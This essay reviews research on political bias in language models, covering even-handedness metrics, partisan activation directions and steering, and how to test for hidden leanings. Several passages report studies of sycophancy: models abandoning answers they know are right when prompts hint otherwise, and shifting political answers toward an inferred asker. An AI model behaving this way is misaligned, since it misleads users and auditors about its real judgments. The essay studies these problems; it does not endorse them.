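The helpfulness figure is an average over all answers, though Phan and colleagues call it a measure of consistency. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50 percent, the same as a model that partially helps both. The even-handedness score does measure equal treatment. None of the first three columns shows which side a model favours.

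Equal treatment is also a questionable goal for some of the pairs. One pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism, and the requests include arguing that each is good. A model that hedges on the first and complies with the second may be responding to the word "racism" rather than favouring a party.

The policy positions have no simple relationship to the other behaviour. Grok 4.3 was closest to zero of the models with a position, but was by far the least even-handed. GPT-5.5 chose policies near those of Democratic politicians, but treated 90 percent of opposing requests comparably. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but Grok 4.3 shows that a position near the middle in forced choices does not guarantee equal help.

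Hedging can make answers look more balanced without making a model more useful to either side. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the standing instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic uses on its website, similar framing rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, while helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4. Their training method rewarded Qwen3-14B for both balanced framing and substantive answers, so the model could not succeed by hedging everything. The training improved every score in the table and moved the model's policy position nearer the middle.

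### Behaviour and activation scores side by side

A brief literature search found no study that compares unequal political help, or unstated political influences, with activation scores. The closest example is a hiring study, *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which uses a direction that represents expertise. Models reviewed 111 résumés for an IT job, and steering along this direction changed how many candidates they hired. The study also compares the expertise scores of accepted and rejected candidates to check whether the decisions match the activations.

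It concludes that a model's behaviour often understates the distinctions the model represents. That is plausible, but some of those distinctions may be knowledge of who employers usually consider competent, which the model does not necessarily use in its own choices. A political version of the study would face the same problem.

It would also have to keep the score separate from the request. A prompt asking for an essay in favour of gun control contains liberal language, so the activations it produces may score as liberal in any model. A researcher could take the score from a neutral question about gun control and check, over many issues, whether it predicts which side gets the better essay. Qwen3-14B would be a good candidate because Phan and colleagues measured its unequal treatment and then reduced it. Ball and colleagues have also already located party signals in a Qwen 3 model of the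 same size.

### Does a silent structure count as a leaning?

Until someone makes that comparison, a model may have a partisan direction with no known effect on its ordinary answers. One view is that a direction that never affects the model's choices is not a leaning, because a leaning is a tendency to favour one side. Every model that can tell Democrats from Republicans represents them differently, even if it treats both with perfect fairness. If the score alone were enough to show a leaning, Tam's Llama model would count as Republican because of its positive scores on subjects such as evolution and cooking.

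This view is persuasive only if "never" covers more than the prompts a researcher tried. A glass that nothing has struck is still fragile, because it would break if something did. Similarly, a model that gives balanced answers about abortion might still favour one side when it ranks job applicants or edits a speech, and tests with a few dozen questions cannot rule this out.

Tam takes the opposite view, calling the neutrality of Llama 3.1 "functional, not structural" and arguing that a model whose partisan structure can be reactivated may be less reliable than its usual answers suggest. The reversals she produced by steering in *The Amplifying Mirror* support this, at least under artificial pressure.

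Research on a related problem shows that later training can greatly change a direction's influence. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies models that give up an answer they know to be right because the prompt hints at another. The share of such switches rose from 5.3 percent in base models to 57.7 percent after training on example answers. The base models already contained a weak version of the direction behind this behaviour, and post-training made it three to five times stronger and changed its orientation. A direction that has little effect in a base model can therefore come to affect behaviour later, but most of this one came from post-training, so inspecting the base model would have given little warning.

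Reactivation matters to a developer or a government agency because a system that can invent quotations for either party is a risk even if it prefers neither. Tam could steer Llama 3.1 in both directions, but the ability to argue for both sides is not a leaning. A leaning requires some asymmetry, such as drifting to the left more easily than to the right under comparable conditions.

Asymmetric shifts can also be misleading. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tells six models that the person asking is a progressive or a conservative Republican. The smallest shift to the right for the conservative was more than three times the largest shift to the left for the progressive. The study attributes this to the models already assuming that the asker wants left-leaning answers, so hearing that the person is progressive changes little. As support, it reports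 that models that started further left moved further right (a correlation of 0.80). With only six models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly one. It could also arise because a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

Telling a model the user's party is a poor way to test for a hidden leaning, because the model may be giving the answer it thinks the user expects. A change that mentions no party would be more informative, such as asking the model to finish a sentence instead of replying in the chat format. If the model then took the same side on issue after issue, its earlier balanced answers would have hidden a leaning. The base version of Llama 3.1 instead took different sides from one unfinished sentence to the next.
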